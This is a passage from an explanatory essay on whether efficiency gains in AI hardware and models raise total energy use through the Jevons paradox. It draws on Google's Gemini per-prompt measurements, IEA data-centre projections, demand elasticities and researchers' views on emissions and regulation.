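Those results may not carry over to AI. People have limited time to drive, and Dimitropoulos and Sorrell note that a household gains little from more heating once its rooms are warm. It is less clear what would limit demand for computation, especially when software can start new tasks without waiting for a person. For language models, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* gives preliminary short-run elasticities just above 1, close to the point where the formula switches from a saving to an increase.

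### When energy is a small part of the price

The formula assumes that making a task ten times as efficient cuts its price to a tenth, but the price also covers the chip, the building and the staff. If electricity accounts for only a tenth of the price, a tenfold improvement in efficiency lowers the price by just 9 percent. With an elasticity of 1.2, use then grows by about 12 percent and total energy use falls by about 89 percent, whereas the formula gives a 58 percent rise.

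Efficient equipment can also cost more to buy. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell argue that studies ignoring this cost may overestimate rebound, because a higher price discourages people from buying more or larger devices. They name computing as a likely exception, because its efficiency and performance have long improved together while equipment became cheaper.

The exception matters for AI data centres, where power often limits how much a chip can do. If a new chip does ten times as much work at the same power and costs the same to buy, the cost of hardware per task falls to a tenth, along with the cost of electricity. Much of the price then falls in proportion, and the simple formula becomes more accurate. Rebound therefore depends partly on whether engineers use an efficiency gain to do more work at the same power or to do the same work with less, which lowers only the electricity bill. The operator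 must also pass the lower costs on to customers, or they have no new reason to use more.

### Uses that did not exist before

An elasticity describes how much more people do of something they already do, so if current use is zero, the formula predicts zero use at any level of efficiency. Jevons knew of such a case in Thomas Savery's early steam pump, which wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run and so burned hardly any coal. Steam power became a large user of coal only after later engineers made engines more efficient.

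Much of Sze's work makes new uses of computing possible. A robot too small to carry an ordinary computer uses no energy for mapping until someone builds a chip like Gleanmer, which can do it on a few milliwatts. After that, every such robot adds to total energy use. Each one uses very little, but economists can't use elasticities measured beforehand to predict how many people will buy.

The formula also holds the task fixed. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell point out that people may buy heavier cars when cars become more efficient, and that studies measuring only the distance driven will miss this. AI developers can likewise use a more efficient chip to run a larger model, which raises the energy per answer again even if the number of answers stays the same.

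Efficiency can also change energy use outside the product that improved. Someone who saves money on electricity may spend it on a flight. Most recent estimates that Gillingham and colleagues reviewed put this indirect rebound at 5 to 15 percent. *Expert Assessment* describes a version in which a household robot gives its owner more time to travel. Efficiency in one industry can also lead to inventions in others. Gillingham and colleagues call this a wild card, because it could raise or lower energy use and reliable estimates are scarce.

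They also object to treating rebound as a pure loss. People use more of a service when it gets cheaper because they value it, so the extra use makes society worse off only if the harm to others, such as from emissions, outweighs the benefit to users. Sze wants efficient chips to make new uses possible, such as battery-powered sensors across farmland, and those sensors would count as rebound.

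## What AI in service shows and how other researchers read it

In August 2025, Google published measurements of the energy its AI assistant, Gemini, uses in everyday service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, less than a television uses in nine seconds (*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). The figure had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024.

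Data centres' total electricity use rose from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 485 in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres built for AI used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

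### How Google measured a prompt

Elsworth and colleagues identified all the models behind the Gemini app, including those that only sort and route prompts, and measured how much power the machines running them drew. They added the energy used by cooling, power conversion and the idle machines Google keeps ready for surges in traffic, then divided the total by the number of prompts. The AI chips accounted for 58 percent of the energy per prompt, ordinary processors and memory for 25 percent, idle machines for 10 percent, and cooling and power conversion for 8 percent.

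These choices affect the answer a lot. Counting only the AI chips, in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, gives 0.10 watt-hours. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt but didn't say what the number included, so it can't be compared with Google's.

Google's median is also unusual. The researchers ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. They avoided the overall mean because a few very demanding prompts would distort it, but total energy use is the mean times the number of prompts, so those prompts matter. The median can fall sharply when a company moves most of its traffic to a smaller model, even if the remaining prompts use as much energy as before.

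The 33-fold reduction therefore doesn't mean that one fixed task now uses 33 times less energy. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to changes in the models and a further 1.4-fold to keeping machines busier. They list methods that Sze also recommends, such as smaller models and fewer bits per number. They write that Google designs its models and chips together, but they don't estimate how much this contributed.

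The measurement leaves out training, data storage, users' own devices and the networks that carry prompts to Google. It covers only text, and Google didn't say how many prompts Gemini answers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the service's total energy use from it.

### Why the total keeps rising

Ordinary chatbot conversations use too little energy to explain the growth. In its full report, the IEA (2026) assumes 10 billion prompts a day, four times ChatGPT's reported volume in mid-2025, and 1 watt-hour per prompt, which is a high estimate. That comes to about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1 percent of what data centres use. Most of the planned capacity must be for other work, such as training, video and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps). The companies that publish energy per prompt haven't said how they will divide their capacity among these uses.

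Agents can use far more energy than chatbots. The IEA estimates that one openly available model uses about 0.05 watt-hours of GPU energy to write a simple answer, and about 50 watt-hours when it works as an agent and reasons at length through four to six steps. The IEA offers the agent figure only as an order of magnitude. If one in a hundred simple requests became an agent task of this kind, the average would rise from 0.05 watt-hours to 0.55, enough to cancel a tenfold efficiency gain, while the median would stay at 0.05.

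In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Data centres built for AI accounted for about two-thirds of the projected increase, with their use rising from roughly 150 terawatt-hours to 465. Davies (2026) reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* that by November the IEA's projection for 2030 was about 1,000 terawatt-hours.

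Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (2020) that computing in the world's data centres grew about 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use grew by only 6 percent. Servers became more efficient, and companies moved work out of small server rooms into large data centres that kept machines busier and spent less energy on cooling. Some of those savings can't be repeated. Google's data centres, for instance, now have an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09, which leaves little overhead to cut.

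*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that efficiency gains once lowered emissions because demand for computation was finite. Demand was already growing fast, but efficiency nearly kept up.

Chips are also improving more slowly than models. By the IEA's figures, leading AI chips do 30 to 40 percent more work per watt each year, so their efficiency doubles every 2.1 to 2.6 years. That is only a little faster than the 2.8 years Sze and her co-authors estimated for car computers. The computation needed to reach a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. Together, the two trends would cut energy per task almost fourfold a year. The rest of the IEA's tenfold figure presumably comes from better batching, lower precision and similar changes in how companies run their models.

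### Whether efficiency caused the growth

These trends don't prove rebound, since AI has also become more capable. But a rough calculation suggests that much of the new use depended on efficiency. If AI data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 and each task took a tenth as much, they could do 15 times as much work as the year before. At the old efficiency, that work would have needed about 1,500 terawatt-hours, which is three times what all data centres used and more than anyone could have supplied to them within a year.

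Even so, data centres might have used as much electricity without the efficiency gains. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes shortages of chips, transformers, gas turbines and grid connections that limit how fast companies can build. If companies were already building as fast as they could, less efficient models would have filled the same data centres and done less work, so the rebound would be 100 percent. If more expensive AI would have discouraged investors, efficiency raised total electricity use and the rebound was over 100 percent.

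The IEA writes that efficiency is encouraging wider adoption and calls this the Jevons paradox. But it projects electricity use from expected server shipments, and shipments alone can't show whether this explanation is right. To find out, researchers would need to compare customers or regions where computing became cheaper with similar ones where it didn't, and record prices, computing use and electricity use in both.

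The closest studies so far estimate the price elasticity of demand, which generally has to be above 1 for the paradox to occur. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects three estimates for cloud computing, and its authors know of none for matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic of AI. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a figure for language models, but it comes from a simulated market in which prices halve, so it depends on the simulation's design.

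| Market | Elasticity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's early cloud service, 2013 | 1.2 | Estimated from cloud demand |
| Groups of rented virtual machines | 0.63 to 0.94 | Estimated from cloud demand |
| Cloud computing at spot and standard prices | about 0.5 | Estimated from cloud demand |
| Language models, by model and provider, 2025 | just above 1 | Daily price differences between providers |
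| Language models, simulated | 1.42 | Simulated halving of prices |

The 2025 figure supports the paradox less than it seems to. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the economists Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues compared providers that sell the same model at different prices. A provider that cuts its price can win customers from rivals, which increases its own sales but not total use. The elasticity for the whole market should therefore be lower, and the economists conclude that the paradox is unlikely in the short run. Their data cover businesses that build models into their own software, not people using chatbots. Daily price changes also can't be used to measure demand from products that cheaper models make possible years later.

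The same study contains evidence that customers use efficiency gains to buy better AI. The price of models as capable as the best of 2023 has fallen about 1,000-fold, but the average price customers pay per token has stayed roughly constant. The economists attribute this steady average to demand for more capable models. If those models use more energy per token, counting tokens will underestimate the rebound.

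### Who should limit total use

At the 2024 workshop, Dally estimated that AI hardware had become 1,250 times as efficient since 2012 and AI software more than 1,000 times as efficient. He also said that Jevons paradox was already happening in AI. The National Academies' account of his remarks describes the paradox as use rising when efficiency rises and costs fall, which is a weaker claim than saying that total energy use rises.

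Dally welcomed the growth because he expected AI to create value in medicine, science and entertainment. Miloš Popovic of Ayar Labs, which develops optical links between chips, said developers need more efficient hardware to make AI applications profitable, so he saw growth as part of the purpose of efficiency. But valuable uses still cause emissions, and where carbon has no price, neither companies nor customers have to weigh that harm against the benefit.

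Tamar Eilam of IBM thought that scientists could reduce the energy used by computation but couldn't solve Jevons paradox, which she considered a matter for governments. This division is sensible because chip designers don't control how many chips people buy, but engineers do influence demand when they choose which model answers requests by default. The IEA reports that competition and users' expectations lead companies to deploy more powerful models than tasks require. Governments would also need engineers to supply measurements, and Eilam wanted transparency built into AI platforms.

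Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argued in 2025 that technical efficiency alone can't ensure a lower environmental impact, because business incentives, policy and social habits also shape how much AI people use. *Expert Assessment* draws on their work to argue that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains in expansion, and that total resource use rises as a result. Dally's enthusiasm for growth fits the claim about reinvestment. But total use rises only if the growth outweighs the saving, and the available elasticities don't establish that it does.

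Vijay Gadepally of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told The Washington Post, as quoted by MIT News, that he expects energy use to rise "whatever we do". He told El Español (2026) in November that companies disclose too little about the electricity large models use, and that AI should adjust its consumption to the power available. He said AI's energy use could fall by up to 30 percent without affecting performance. Even across every AI data centre, that saving wouldn't have offset the growth of 2025, as use would still have risen by 5 percent (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05).

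Adjusting consumption to the power supply could reduce emissions further. Dally saw no technical obstacle to this but warned that companies might not want to slow down expensive chips when renewable power is scarce.

### Emissions from training and manufacturing

In 2022, David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, published *The carbon footprint of machine learning training will plateau, then shrink*. Their forecast depended on the whole field adopting efficient models, specialised chips, and well-run data centres with clean electricity. Companies don't publish enough about training for anyone to check the forecast fully. Patterson also co-wrote Google's 2025 study, which leaves training to future work.

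The available evidence makes a plateau in training energy unlikely. Dally told the workshop that the computation needed to train models was still growing more than tenfold a year. His estimate of hardware progress works out to about 1.8-fold a year, so the energy to train a leading model would still grow more than fivefold a year. The IEA reports that inference now uses more energy than training, but training energy can keep growing even as its share of the total shrinks.

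Patterson's forecast was about carbon, so cleaner electricity could still make it come true. Google reported lower emissions from electricity in 2024 than in 2023, although it used more electricity. Those figures include credit for the clean power it buys. On that basis, its electricity caused 94 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour in 2024, compared with 345 for the grids that its data centres use.

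The choice between those figures affects the answer to a question from Carole-Jean Wu of Meta, who asked the panel how emissions from making hardware compare with those from running it. Wu studies the whole life cycle of computing hardware. She co-wrote *Chasing Carbon* (2021), which found that manufacturing and infrastructure caused most of the emissions of modern mobile and data-centre equipment.

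Sze and Dally disagreed about manufacturing's share of emissions without giving figures for AI chips, but Google has since published some. Its median prompt causes about 0.023 grams of emissions from electricity and 0.010 grams from hardware, mainly its manufacture, so hardware accounts for about 30 percent of the total. With the grid figure of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, emissions from electricity rise to 0.083 grams and the hardware's share falls to 11 percent. Dally's view that manufacturing is a small part fits the second calculation better than the first.

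### Where Sze stands

The workshop proceedings record no comment from Sze on Jevons paradox. In 2022 she warned that people use technologies more when they are efficient, a view similar to that of Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, although she hasn't examined the business incentives they emphasise. Like Dally, she also wants AI to be used more widely.

Her 2020 advice on reporting energy use and timing experiments is close to Gadepally's. Like Wu, she wants engineers to consider emissions from manufacturing as well as from use.

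Sze goes beyond the role Eilam gave to engineers when she asks people to limit demand themselves by using AI selectively, instead of leaving that to governments. But this restraint is voluntary, and a company that sells AI by the token has little reason to discourage use. In her talks and interviews on AI's footprint, Sze hasn't taken a position on capping data centres' electricity use, pricing carbon or requiring companies to disclose their energy use.
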